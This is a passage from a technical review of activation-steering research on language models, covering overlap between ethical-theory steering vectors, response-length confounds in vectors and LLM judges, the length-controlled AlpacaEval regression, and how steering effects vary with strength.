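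The vectors share so much because of how they are constructed. An instruction to apply Kantian deontology differs from a neutral one because it calls for a theory and because it specifies which theory, and the subtraction keeps both differences. To see what the shared part represents, Xu and Sun recorded activations under an instruction to apply an ethical framework that did not name one. At every layer, the shared part was closer to the effect of this instruction than to that of a filler paragraph of matched length. Vectors for virtue ethics and two kinds of contract theory had the same large component.

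The part that the ethical vectors share may not be specific to ethics. Xu and Sun also built vectors for an economic and a legal perspective, and the part those two shared had a cosine similarity of about 0.7 with the part shared by the ethical vectors. Much of this shared part seems to represent a request to apply some named point of view.

Adding the shared part alone moved responses toward Kantianism by a seventh to a third as much as instructions did. Some of this shift comes from disturbing the model in general, because a random vector of the same length also lowered the utilitarian score. The shared part had a clearly larger effect than the random vector only in OLMo. An experimenter who had built only the Kantian vector could have mistaken this shift for evidence that the vector worked.

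### Stronger steering, and a contrast with tone

Xu and Sun repeated the test with the vectors at the full size of the average shift ($\alpha = 1$) and at twice that size. They also built vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone in the same way, from instructions that named the tone. The cosine between the two tones' vectors was only 0.2 to 0.5, so by the formula above a quarter or more of their squared length is specific. The table shows the average specificity on eight situations.

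| Model | Theories, α = 1 | Theories, α = 2 | Tones, α = 1 | Tones, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

At $\alpha = 2$, the tone vectors passed the test on every model and were a quarter to four tenths as effective as tone instructions. The vectors for ethical theories passed only on OLMo, where their specificity was about a sixth that of instructions and the loss of text quality exceeded Xu and Sun's limits. Even on OLMo, both vectors lowered the utilitarian score, though the Kantian vector lowered it more.

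The evidence for strict equivalence is weaker at these strengths. With eight situations, the confidence intervals are wide, and at $\alpha = 1$ only Llama's pair is demonstrably below the margin. The estimates are still very small compared with the 0.74 to 0.98 that instructions achieved on the same situations.

The tone result shows that a vector of this kind can pass the test, but overlap may not be the only reason the ethical vectors fail. Subbiah and colleagues had found tone among the easiest writing traits to steer, and writing a utilitarian argument, unlike adopting a pessimistic tone, requires identifying who gains and who loses in the case at hand.

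Xu and Sun removed what the Kantian and utilitarian vectors share by steering along the difference between them, but this did not match the selectivity of instructions, so overlap is not the whole problem. At its natural size, the difference direction recovered about a tenth of that selectivity, no more than a random vector as long as the full theory vectors. Scaled up to as much as four times that size, it recovered between a quarter and four tenths with acceptable text. A random vector of comparable length recovered at most an eighth, so the effect depends on the direction and not only on its size. At eight times the natural size, Llama and Qwen came close to half but lost coherence or accuracy, and OLMo's responses ran on until they hit the length limit.

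Averaging over situations does not explain the rest of the gap. In another experiment, Xu and Sun gave each situation its own vector, the exact difference between its activations under the Kantian and the utilitarian instruction, and this also recovered about a tenth. Adding the exact difference in activations between the instruction for one theory and the neutral instruction did no better, with an average specificity of at most 0.06. They then replaced the activation of the prompt's last token, at every layer, with the one it would have had under the full instruction. The model predicted the first word of its answer exactly as if it had read the instruction, but the specificity over the whole response was at most 0.02.

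This happens because, after the first word, the model attends again to all the earlier tokens, which in this experiment contained no instruction. A real instruction stays in the text, so the model can attend to it for every word it writes. Jafari and colleagues had made a similar point in work on training, where they changed attention itself rather than adding a vector.

Xu and Sun did not try adding their vectors to all tokens of the prompt, which Sauter and Schirmer had found to be much more effective than steering at the last token alone.

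### Which other vectors are affected

The result counts most directly against vectors that contrast a request with its absence. Many earlier experiments used vectors that contrast two opposite requests, such as generous and selfish play. Both sides then include a request for a point of view, so the subtraction removes it. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) similarly made vectors for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity by subtracting the average activation for the other moral concerns, or for breaches of non-moral conventions. Steering with these vectors shifted the behaviour relevant to each concern in predictable ways.

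Yuan and colleagues' directions also contrast one theory with the other, which fits their finding that directions from plain requests for a theory performed much worse. It is still unknown whether their method changes the reasoning as much as it changes the label. In Xu and Sun's experiments, a direction of this kind reproduced well under half of an instruction's effect on the reasoning, but they used different models and did not test the edits to feed-forward units.

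The task-preference vector is less exposed to this problem because Gilg and colleagues derived it from choices rather than from a request, and they were looking for a component common to all tasks. Their experiment also requires the vector to favour one task over another in the same prompt. Other properties, such as salience, could explain the same choices, so a natural comparison would be a vector trained to predict which task stands out. For Sauter and Schirmer, the equivalent would be to apply the emotional vector to the relational scenarios and vice versa. If all three vectors worked equally well in every kind of scenario, there would be little reason to think that each captures what it is named for.

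Activation differences from fine-tuning are more worrying because they include everything the training changed, intended or not. Cao and colleagues' secure-code control was in effect a competing target. *Geometry of Values* (2026) applies the remedy to weights. It takes the weight difference from fine-tuning a model to prefer one value over another, such as honesty over justice, and removes the component that lies along a general instruction-following vector. The remainder isolates the preference well enough that task arithmetic with it produces a model with the opposite stance. Xu and Sun did not test any trained vectors, so their result doesn't show how much vectors from fine-tuning or from preference pairs overlap.

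The result also leaves open what happens in larger models, since the models tested had 7 to 9 billion parameters. *How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* (2026) covers six moral systems and 13 models with up to 72 billion parameters. Each system had its own distinguishable direction, but steering with one system's direction could largely replace steering with another's, though not equally well for every target. This overlap is therefore unlikely to be a peculiarity of small models. Separate directions are also weaker evidence than they seem, because Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, found that probes for ethical theories partly pick up the wording of the benchmark questions.

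## Controlling for response length and other confounds

A vector can pick up accidental properties of the examples it is built from, such as the wording of a benchmark or the length of the text. Kind answers are often longer than unkind ones, and helpful answers are usually longer than refusals, so a vector built from such examples may partly steer the model toward long answers. A judge's preference for long answers can then inflate the vector's apparent effect.

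### Where length comes in

The preferred response in a preference pair is often the longer one, and reward models trained on such pairs tend to favor longer answers. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024), ten reward models gave GPT-4's concise answers an average score of 1.16, its ordinary answers 3.23 and its detailed answers 4.09. A steering vector trained on similar pairs can learn the same preference. The difference in length was extreme in the pairs used for Cao and colleagues' refusal vector, which contrasted full answers with one-sentence refusals.

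Averaging activations over all tokens of an answer, as is done for Sun and Zhang's altruism vector and many others, can also add an effect of length to the vector. Activations change in the course of an answer, and long answers have more late tokens. In an invented example, one number in the activation starts at 0 and rises by 0.01 with every token, in generous and selfish answers alike. Its average is about 1 over an answer of 200 tokens and about 0.25 over one of 50. If the generous answers are the long ones, the difference-in-means vector has 0.75 in that position solely because of length.

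Dropping the averaging over tokens is an unattractive solution because the steering vector can stop working. In *Causal-Steer* (Wang, Yao and Chen, 2026), steering Qwen2.5 7B towards complex or simple explanations gave difficulty ratings of 8.42 and 2.77 respectively with averaging, but 4.26 and 4.73 without it.

Steering can also change how much a model writes, even when the vector is meant to change another behaviour. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured how steering towards one behaviour affects others, across 67 behaviours and three models. A single dimension, from terse to elaborate answers, explained about 64 per cent of the variance in these effects. Initiative, depth of explanation and step-by-step support rose together while concision fell, or the reverse.

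Finally, judges favour longer answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) had a GPT-4 judge compare a GPT-4 model's ordinary answers with answers the same model gave when told how detailed to be. When they asked the model for as much detail as possible, its answers won 64.3 per cent of the comparisons, against 22.9 per cent when they asked it to be concise.

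Unequal training texts distort the steering vector, while longer steered answers and a biased judge distort the measurement of its effect. Experimenters need separate controls for these two problems.

### Controls while building the vector

The most direct control is to use pairs in which both responses have the same number of tokens. This removes the length difference from the training data and from the averages. The vector may still lengthen answers, because the examples can differ in other ways that lead a model to write more, such as an interest in the other person's problems. Matching also changes the examples. A 200-token refusal is unusual, and padding or cutting a response can alter its meaning or quality, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge about their own length-matched comparisons. It would also be useful to build a vector from long and short answers that are equally kind, and use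 it as the competitor in a competing-target test.

When a vector comes from contrasting prompts, one prompt is often longer than the other. Xu and Sun's ethical instructions included a definition of an ethical theory, while their neutral instruction did not. They therefore built a control vector from a filler paragraph as long as the definitions but with no moral content. Steering with it left both ethical scores unchanged. Vectors from instructions that only named a theory also moved responses much as vectors from full definitions did. Together, these results make it unlikely that the amount of added text alone produced the effects. But Xu and Sun applied the filler vector at its original norm, and the test would be weaker if that norm was smaller than those of the ethical vectors. The filler paragraph also controls only for prompt length, not for any effect a vector has on response length.

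Extraction from activation differences runs the same text through the fine-tuned model and the original, so the texts cannot differ in length. Wang, Yao and Chen chose this approach because subtracting activations on two different sets of texts cancels their content only if the sets match very closely. In their experiments, though, leaving out the subtraction weakened steering only slightly. The difficulty rating fell from 8.42 to 7.90 when they steered towards complexity, and rose from 2.77 to 2.85 when they steered towards simplicity.

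Comparing two models on identical text doesn't remove the effect of length if training taught one of them to write longer responses. The activation difference then includes that tendency, even when the text is short. The method also requires both models to read the same response. Wang, Yao and Chen describe averaging over generated tokens, and if each model generates its own answer to a shared prompt, the answers can differ in length.

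A vector that already exists can be corrected by projection. Let $u$ be a length direction, for example the average activation on long answers minus the average on short ones. The corrected vector is

$$v' = v - \frac{v \cdot u}{\lVert u \rVert^2}\, u$$

which has no component along $u$. With the vector $v = (2, -1, 2)$ from the earlier examples and $u = (0, 0, 1)$, the result is $(2, -1, 0)$. Its length is 2.2, compared with 3 for the original, so a fair comparison has to rescale one of them. Otherwise a weaker effect may only reflect a smaller push.

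Projection removes length from the vector at one layer, but later layers can still turn what remains into longer answers. Ong and colleagues found that the similarity between two steering vectors poorly predicts how steering with one affects the behaviour the other targets. The best similarity measure they tried explained at most 23 per cent of the variation. Similarity is symmetric, so no such measure could predict these asymmetric effects well. On Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. A vector at right angles to the length direction may therefore still change length, which can only be checked by counting tokens.

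For vectors trained on preference pairs, the training objective should control for response length. BiPO sums log-probabilities over the whole response, which gives long responses more influence. If a vector raises the log-probability of every token by 0.01, a preferred response of 200 tokens gains 2, while one of 50 tokens gains 0.5. RePS, the reference-free method of Wu and colleagues, divides the sum by the number of tokens, so both responses gain 0.01.

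Averaging the log-probability over tokens removes the advantage of having more terms in the sum, but a vector can still learn that preferred responses are long. Suppose that a vector makes the model less likely to stop, lowering the log-probability of the end-of-response token by 1. A rejected response of 50 tokens then loses 0.02 per token and a preferred one of 200 tokens loses only 0.005, so the gap widens in favour of the preferred response even though the vector has only discouraged the model from stopping.

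### Controls while measuring the effect

Scoring only the first tokens of each answer, say the first 50, prevents a judge from rewarding an answer for continuing past that point. However, the judge then sees only the opening, where a model may offer sympathy before it gives cold advice, or restate the question before it says anything kind. Truncation also doesn't equalize length when an answer ends before the cutoff, for example after 20 tokens.

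Fixed-format answers avoid the problem more completely, because the answers A and B are the same length, but they have another confound. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built vectors from questions about social norms with answers labelled A, B and C, then assigned the letters to different answers. With contrastive activation addition, the method of Panickssery and colleagues, the vector changed the scores of the original letters more than those of the original meanings. A small component with 15.4 per cent of the vector's squared length preserved 96.3 per cent of this effect. So part of an apparent change in judgement may be a preference for a letter. Testing the vector with reassigned letters would reveal this, much as Zhang and colleagues' cognitive reflection questions tested for a general push towards large numbers.

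A fixed-format test can also miss an effect. In *Steering Under Compression*, Bhandari and Wade (2026) added a vector only at the last token, and accuracy on a multiple-choice knowledge test stayed flat across all strengths. A multiple-choice question needs a single prediction, so the vector acts once, whereas in a written answer it acts again at every new token. When they added the vector at every position of the prompt, accuracy fell from 80 to 36 per cent. A flat result on such a test is therefore weak evidence of what the same vector does to generated text.

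### The regression behind length-controlled AlpacaEval

Experimenters who want ratings of whole answers can correct for length statistically. The best-known example is the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval, which Dubois and colleagues introduced in 2024. For each of AlpacaEval's 805 instructions, a judge model compares the tested model's answer with a baseline model's. The win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers the tested model's answer.

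Dubois and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to these preferences. With $m$ for the tested model, $b$ for the baseline and $x$ for the instruction, the probability that $m$ wins is

$$P(m \text{ wins}) = \sigma\Big( (\theta_m - \theta_b) \;+\; \phi\,\tanh\!\Big(\frac{L_m - L_b}{s}\Big) \;+\; (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x \Big)$$

- $\sigma$ is the same logistic function as in the DPO loss.
- $\theta_m - \theta_b$ is the model term, the general advantage of the tested model over the baseline.
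- $L_m - L_b$ is the difference in length between the two answers, and $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference. The function tanh levels off at 1 and −1, so each further increase in length counts for less. An answer one standard deviation longer than the baseline's gets 0.76, and an answer three standard deviations longer gets 0.995.
- $\phi$ measures how strongly the judge's preference follows length for this pair of models.
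- $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the instruction for the baseline, and $\psi_m - \psi_b$ measures how much that difficulty affects the comparison. A baseline might be especially good at programming, for example.

Removing the length term and averaging the resulting probabilities over all instructions gives the length-controlled win rate. For example, suppose the model term is 0.2, $\phi = 1$, the instruction term is zero and the model's answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The sum is then 0.96, which gives a win rate of 72 per cent. Without the length term, the sum is 0.2 and the win rate is 55 per cent. Two models with identical answers still get 50 per cent each, and swapping the models turns a win rate of 55 per cent into 45 per cent.

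The correction made the score much harder to manipulate. Depending on how much detail the prompt requested, the GPT-4 model had scored between 22.9 and 64.3 per cent, and it now scored between 41.9 and 51.6 per cent. The score's correlation with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on votes by human users, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 ($p = 0.07$ for the difference). Dubois and colleagues also tried two simpler corrections. The length-normalised rate divides the win rate by a function of the average difference in length. The length-balanced rate is the average of two win rates, one for answers longer than the baseline's and one for shorter answers.

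| Score | Variation between concise, ordinary and verbose prompts | Correlation with human ranking | Gain from cutting poor answers short (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain win rate | 26% | 0.94 | 0.0 |
| Length-controlled | 10% | 0.98 | 8.5 |
| Length-normalised | 15% | 0.96 | 3.6 |
| Length-balanced | 15% | 0.95 | 40.8 |

The last column describes an attack on the correction. Dubois and colleagues cut nearly all of GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, keeping only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The uncorrected win rate was 3.7 per cent. A regression without safeguards raised it to 25.9 per cent, because it attributed the losses to the answers' length and predicted that longer answers would have won. Adding a penalty that keeps $\phi$ small reduced this to 12.2 per cent.

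The same weakness affects steering experiments. The regression estimates $\phi$ from whether a model wins more often on instructions where its answer is relatively long. If a vector lengthens every answer by about 100 tokens, the length term is almost the same for every instruction, and the regression can hardly separate it from the model term. Regression works only if some steered answers are as short as some unsteered ones.

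### Later findings on length bias

Hu and colleagues objected that the correction removes too much. They had GPT-4 answer the AlpacaEval instructions in different styles and compared the judge's win rates with those from human raters.

| Style of answer | Human raters | Judge, plain | Judge, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 |

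People also strongly preferred detailed answers, and the plain win rate was closer to their verdicts than the length-controlled one in every row. A length-controlled score estimates what the preference would be at equal length, so we would expect it to differ somewhat from people's actual preferences. But Dubois and colleagues had used agreement with people as evidence for their correction. The two results are compatible because a correction can improve the ranking of models while misjudging one model's deliberately short answers.

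Hu and colleagues also argue that judges respond more to the amount of information in an answer than to its length. When they pasted GPT-4's answer three times, the repeated version lost to the single copy more often than it won. Answers they asked GPT-4 to fill with broad, unrelated details also lost. Instead of using regression, they have the judge compare each tested answer with a reference answer in the same 200-word length range. The judge's win rates then came within about one point of the human ones. This method works only if the reference answers are equally good at every length, and GPT-4 had to write them to specified lengths.

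*Judging the Judges* (2026) shows how much judges differ. It separates length from quality by testing five judges on answers padded with filler and on answers cut short. Claude slightly penalised filler, with a bias of −0.12, and chose the complete answer over the truncated one 96 per cent of the time. Correcting such a judge's ratings by subtracting a fixed bonus per token would introduce an error.

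*PRIMEAPE* (2026) compares judges with human annotators in several languages. On average, the judges favoured longer responses by 4.7 points more than people did. GPT-4o-mini favoured them by 11.3 points more, and Phi-4-mini by 2.0 points less. When the annotators considered a pair tied but the judge did not, the judge picked the longer response 68.7 per cent of the time, from 53.6 per cent in Yoruba to 79.4 per cent in Spanish. The judges also favoured the first response on every criterion, and gave the same verdict in both orders in only 62 to 70 per cent of cases. Showing each pair in both orders controls for position but not for length.

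A judge's bias can also depend on the task. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which examines ratings of medical answers, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise in its rubric score of 0.59 on one dataset and up to 1.23 on another. These comparisons hold the question and the judge fixed and adjust for which model wrote the answer, but they can't distinguish a bias toward length from a sound judgement that the longer answer was more complete.

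Length bias is easier to measure when the right verdict is known. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) defines it as a judge's accuracy when the better answer is longer, minus its accuracy when the better answer is shorter. A judge that is right 80 per cent of the time in the first case and 60 per cent in the second has a bias of 20 percentage points. Length can also affect accuracy without making a judge favour longer or shorter answers. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) tests four strong judges on six datasets. Accuracy generally fell with length on three datasets, but on a fourth some judges did better on longer texts.

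Experimenters therefore have to measure their own judge's bias on the kind of answers their experiment produces, rather than take a correction from the literature.

### When length is an effect of steering

The numbers in this example are invented. Steering raises a judge's kindness rating by 14 points and lengthens the average answer by 100 tokens. The judge adds 0.1 point for every token. Length then accounts for $0.1 \times 100 = 10$ points, and the adjusted effect is

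$$14 - 0.1 \times 100 = 4$$

Answer length is a *mediator*, a step on one of the paths by which steering affects the rating. It isn't a confounder in the strict sense, which is something that influences both the treatment and the outcome. An answer's length can't influence whether the experimenter steered the model, because the answer comes afterwards. The 14 points are the *total effect* of steering on the rating. That effect is real, though the rating may not measure kindness. The 4 points are an estimate of the *direct effect*, the difference steering would make if the length of the answers were held fixed. Dubois and colleagues also describe length as an undesirable mediator.

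The direct effect is the right quantity only if the extra length is worthless. If the steered model uses its 100 extra tokens to ask how the person is coping and to offer practical help, those tokens are part of the kindness, and the adjustment removes much of what the vector was supposed to produce. The adjustment is justified if the extra tokens are repetition, but we can't tell from a token count whether they are.

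The figure of 0.1 point per token may also be wrong. Experimenters often estimate it from the same answers by regressing the rating on length and steering, which can show an effect where none exists. In the next invented example, the judge ignores length, and steering adds 100 tokens to every answer without changing any rating.

| Question | Unsteered answer | Steered answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 200 tokens, rating 50 | 300 tokens, rating 50 |
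| Serious | 300 tokens, rating 70 | 400 tokens, rating 70 |

A regression fits these four answers perfectly with a bonus of 0.2 points per token and a steering effect of −20 points, but both estimates are wrong. Serious questions lead to longer answers and higher ratings, so length appears to raise the rating. When a steered and an unsteered answer have the same length, the steered one responds to a trivial question and the unsteered one to a serious question, so steering appears to lower the rating. Comparing the ratings without adjusting for length gives the correct steering effect, which is zero.

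Comparing answers to the same question removes this bias, and the instruction term in Dubois and colleagues' regression partly does this. But a similar bias can arise among answers to the same question. If the model addresses the emotional side of a problem in one answer, that answer may be both longer and kinder, and the regression will attribute the kindness to length.

A better way to estimate the bonus is to pad the same answers with filler that doesn't improve them, as in *Judging the Judges*, and measure how the ratings change. Subtracting the bonus then requires one further assumption, that adding a token raises the rating of a steered answer as much as that of an unsteered one.

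Studies should report the effect with and without adjustment for length, the method of adjustment, and the average length of the answers with and without steering. In the first example, the effect on the rating is 14 points, of which 4 are not explained by the judge's bonus for length. If the two estimates are close, length hardly matters, but if they are far apart, someone has to read the additional text and decide whether it contains the behaviour.

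### Steering studies that measured length

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, measured response length in an experiment that used judged ratings. They used a system prompt to make a model dismissive towards distressed users or dishonest about its own mistakes, then tried to restore compassion or honesty by steering. They computed the steering vectors from activations averaged over whole responses, so a difference in length between the two sets of responses could have affected the vectors.

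On Llama 3.3 70B, steering towards honesty with a fixed vector raised the honesty rating from 24 to 75 out of 100 while answer length stayed stable. On Qwen3.6 27B, a fixed vector raised the compassion rating from 20 to 71. The steered answers remained far shorter than those the model wrote under a compassionate system prompt, which averaged several hundred tokens and scored 83. Greater length can't explain either gain, although Herbster and colleagues don't calculate a length-adjusted effect.

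Steering Llama towards compassion, by contrast, lengthened the average answer from about 360 to about 1,000 tokens at $\alpha = 4$ and above. Generation was limited to 1,024 tokens, so most of these answers must have reached the limit. Coherence also collapsed at high strengths, so it's unlikely that the answers were longer simply because they had more content. At the recommended strength, $\alpha = 2$, the compassion rating was 78. Two variants that move only the activations on the dismissive side of a threshold reached 71 and 75, with answers no longer than those under the compassionate prompt. Most of the gain on Llama therefore didn't require unusually long answers either.

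To make answers of different lengths comparable, Herbster and colleagues used only the first 50 tokens for three other measurements: how far steering moved the activations along the vector, how much it changed them overall, and how probable the steered text was under the unsteered model. The cut-off can help with the last measurement because repetitive text is easy to predict, so over a whole answer, rambling could pass for natural writing. The compassion and honesty ratings had no such cut-off, so the judge could still have rewarded length.

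Bhandari and Wade steered for length itself, so they could measure the effect without a judge. They built vectors from pairs of verbose and terse responses to the same prompts and counted the tokens in the steered model's reasoning. They tested four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, each at full precision and in two quantized versions, which store the weights with fewer bits. Quantization hardly changed the results. On Qwen2.5 7B, raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 40 increased the median length from 203 to 258 tokens. Shortening worked less well, and the reasoning got only 12 to 30 per cent shorter before the models began to return empty answers.

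They counted an output as a failure if it reached the limit of 2,048 tokens without ending, or if it became repetitive. They calculated the median length from the remaining outputs and reported the failure rate next to it. Suppose that steering makes three answers out of ten run to the limit, while the other seven average 250 tokens. The average over all ten is 789 tokens, which is not typical of either group. The average over the successful seven is 250, but without the failure rate, a reader would not know that the model often failed to stop.

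Leaving out failed outputs can also create a bias, because the answers that steering lengthens most are the most likely to hit the limit. The remaining answers then understate the lengthening. When Bhandari and Wade determined how large an effect steering could achieve, they therefore ignored any strength at which more than 10 per cent of the outputs failed.

Without that rule, their comparison of accuracy losses was badly wrong. They wanted to measure how much accuracy in school mathematics a model loses at the steering strength that produces a given share of the largest effect. If empty answers count as having length zero, the largest effect on length is a complete breakdown, and the chosen strength is close to the point where the model breaks down. The measured loss of accuracy averaged 53 percentage points where at least 30 per cent of outputs failed near the chosen strength, and 8 points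 where fewer than 5 per cent failed.

The same bookkeeping is useful for ratings and parsed choices. If a steered model names no amount in a third of its dictator games, its average gift covers only the games in which it stayed coherent, so readers need to know what share was left out.

Few studies report the effect of a steering vector both with and without length control. Ong and colleagues come closest. They found that response length accounts for at most 19 per cent of the side effects they measured. That is less than one might expect when the main pattern runs from terse to elaborate, but elaboration involves more than the number of tokens, so correcting for length can leave much of it in place.

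Hu and colleagues tested the Tülu 2 models before and after preference training with DPO, first against AlpacaEval's ordinary reference answers and then against references of matching length.

| Model size | Average length before and after DPO (words) | Gain in win rate, ordinary references | Gain in win rate, length-matched references |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 204 → 283 | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| 13B | 193 → 277 | 6.5 | 5.1 |
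| 70B | 184 → 267 | 8.3 | 7.0 |

DPO made the answers 39 to 45 per cent longer, and 68 to 84 per cent of the gain in win rate remained after length matching. These percentages somewhat overstate how much remained, because the models already won more often against the length-matched references before DPO. When win rates are this low, the same improvement adds more percentage points from a higher starting level. In log-odds, the scale the AlpacaEval regression uses, only 53 to 67 per cent of the gain remained.

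## How the effect changes with steering strength

The share of DPO's gain that remained after length matching depended on whether the gain was measured in percentage points or log-odds. The choice of scale matters even more when an experimenter varies the steering strength, because the same results can form a straight line in log-odds and an S-shaped curve in probabilities.

### Straight lines and S-curves

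Suppose that a model chooses between two answers, A and B. The log-odds of A are the logarithm of A's probability divided by B's, which equals the difference between their logits. Leaving out the final rescaling, adding $\alpha v$ at the last layer changes the log-odds by

$$\alpha\, v \cdot (e_A - e_B)$$

where $e_A$ and $e_B$ are the two answers' output embeddings, so the change is proportional to $\alpha$. If the experimenter steers at an earlier layer, the layers in between are non-linear, but a small enough push still has a nearly proportional effect. In this invented example, each unit of $\alpha$ adds 2 to the log-odds:

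| Steering strength $\alpha$ | Log-odds of A | Probability of A | Gain over the previous row (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −4 | 1.8% | – |
| 0 | −2 | 11.9% | 10.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 50.0% | 38.1 |
| 2 | 2 | 88.1% | 38.1 |
| 3 | 4 | 98.2% | 10.1 |

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) derives the same relationship by treating steering as a change in the model's prior belief. In this account, examples in the prompt act as evidence for a concept, such as a persona the model should adopt, and steering adds a constant to the concept's log-odds regardless of that evidence. In the paper's experiments, the share of responses that matched a persona followed an S-curve as steering strength increased. But the main analysis covers only strengths at which the belief changes steadily in one direction.

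Because the curve is S-shaped, the ratio between the effects in two settings can change with steering strength. Suppose that the table describes a model in a chat, and that the same model working as an agent has an identical curve shifted one unit to the right. At $\alpha = 1$, steering raises the probability by 38 points in the chat and by 10 in the agent, so the effect looks about a quarter as large in the agent. At $\alpha = 3$, it raises both by 86 points. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) rejects ratios of slopes because its fitted curves were not straight lines, so a slope would have depended on the chosen range of strengths. It instead measures the horizontal distance between the curves, which in this example is always one unit.

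### Why token probabilities rise and then fall

A model usually chooses among thousands of tokens, and in that case most tokens' probabilities don't follow an S-curve as steering strength changes. Taimeskhanov and colleagues explain why, using a simplified model that leaves out nearly everything in a transformer except its last step. In this model, each context has its own freely chosen activation, and one matrix turns activations into logits. The vocabulary is divided into separate groups of tokens, one per concept, and every context contains tokens from only one group. A token is more probable after a context of its own concept than after a context of any other concept. They also assume perfect training, so the model's probabilities equal those in the data.

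Let $v$ be the difference-in-means vector between contexts of the target concept and other contexts. If $p_0(z)$ is the unsteered probability of token $z$, these assumptions give

$$p_\alpha(z) = \frac{p_0(z)\, e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_{z'} p_0(z')\, e^{\alpha M(z')}}$$

where $M(z)$ is the token's average log-probability after contexts of the target concept minus its average after the others. It is positive for tokens that belong to the target concept and zero or negative for the rest. Taking the logarithm and differentiating,

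$$\frac{d}{d\alpha} \log p_\alpha(z) = M(z) - \bar M_\alpha$$

where $\bar M_\alpha$ is the average of $M$ over all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. A token therefore gains probability as long as its $M$ is above the average. But steering moves probability towards tokens with a high $M$, which raises the average. It eventually overtakes every token except those with the highest $M$, and from then on their probabilities fall. Off-target tokens have a lower $M$, so the average overtakes them first and they peak at a smaller $\alpha$.

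In an invented example, an experimenter steers towards joy and the model has only four possible next tokens:

| Token | $M$ | $\alpha = 0$ | $\alpha = 0.5$ | $\alpha = 1$ | $\alpha = 2$ | $\alpha = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ecstatic | 3 | 1% | 5% | 18% | 60% | 93% |
| happy | 2 | 4% | 12% | 26% | 32% | 7% |
| fine | 0 | 45% | 50% | 40% | 7% | 0% |
| sad | −1 | 50% | 33% | 16% | 1% | 0% |

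"Fine" peaks just below $\alpha = 0.5$, although it is unrelated to joy, and "happy" peaks at about 1.6. Together, "happy" and "ecstatic" rise from 5 to 17, 44, 92 and nearly 100 per cent, so the concept as a whole still follows an S-curve. At $\alpha = 4$, the model outputs "ecstatic" almost every time. The useful range lies between the strength at which the concept dominates the output and the strength at which a single token does, and its position varies with the context.

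The theory also gives the cost of weak steering. For small $\alpha$, the model's average prediction loss rises by

$$\Delta \text{loss} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\alpha^2\, \overline{\text{Var}(M)}$$

where the last factor is the variance of $M$ over the next token, averaged over contexts. There is no term in $\alpha$ itself because the unsteered model already predicts its data as well as possible, so a small step in either direction costs very little. For the four tokens above the variance is 0.6, and the loss rises by 0.003 at $\alpha = 0.1$ and by four times as much at 0.2. This is an average over all the training text. Steering can still improve a model at a particular task, as the vectors for school mathematics did.

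Unlike the simple model, real transformers rescale activations to a standard size before each layer and before the logits. If $\alpha$ is very large, the vector is much larger than the original activation, and after rescaling only the vector's direction remains. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the logits then approach a fixed limit that doesn't depend on the prompt, which is why the loss stops rising.

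They tested the theory on twelve concepts, such as joy, evil and medicine, and on eleven models with between 9 million and 8 billion parameters, from a one-layer transformer they trained themselves to Qwen3 8B. As steering strength increased, the probabilities of most tokens they tracked did rise and then fall, while a few rose throughout. At $\alpha = 200$, the most probable tokens under steering towards joy included "happiness" and "laughter". The loss, measured on a million tokens of web text, was U-shaped around zero steering strength on every model and flat at large strengths.

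The S-curve was less consistent for whole concepts. For each strength, Taimeskhanov and colleagues generated 32 answers to each of 12 prompts and used a judge model to check whether the concept was present. Most of the curves were S-shaped, but the pattern was weaker for difficult concepts such as lying and for vectors added in early layers. Sometimes the output became mostly punctuation. On Gemma 3 1B, the curve for evil rose, dipped and rose again, partly because the judge had counted words like "cold" and "sad" as evil. A stricter judging prompt removed most of the early rise.

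The original judging prompt accepted any word related to the concept, even in a sentence that made no sense. A rising curve therefore shows that the concept appears in the text, but the answer may still be unusable.

### Preference and utility

Xu and colleagues measure the two separately. They take a prompt with two reference answers, $y_+$ with the target behaviour and $y_-$ with its opposite, and compute

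$$\text{preference} = \log \frac{P(y_+)}{P(y_-)}, \qquad \text{utility} = \log \frac{P(y_+) + P(y_-)}{1 - P(y_+) - P(y_-)}$$

Preference measures how strongly the model favours the target answer over the other answer, and utility measures how much probability it gives to the two together. Suppose that steering lowers the probability of the target answer from 0.30 to 0.06 and that of the other answer from 0.10 to 0.005. Preference rises from 1.1 to 2.5, even though the target answer has become five times less likely, and utility falls from −0.4 to −2.7. An experimenter who looked only at preference would call this a success. Utility is a strict measure because it counts every answer other than these two as a failure, including good ones.

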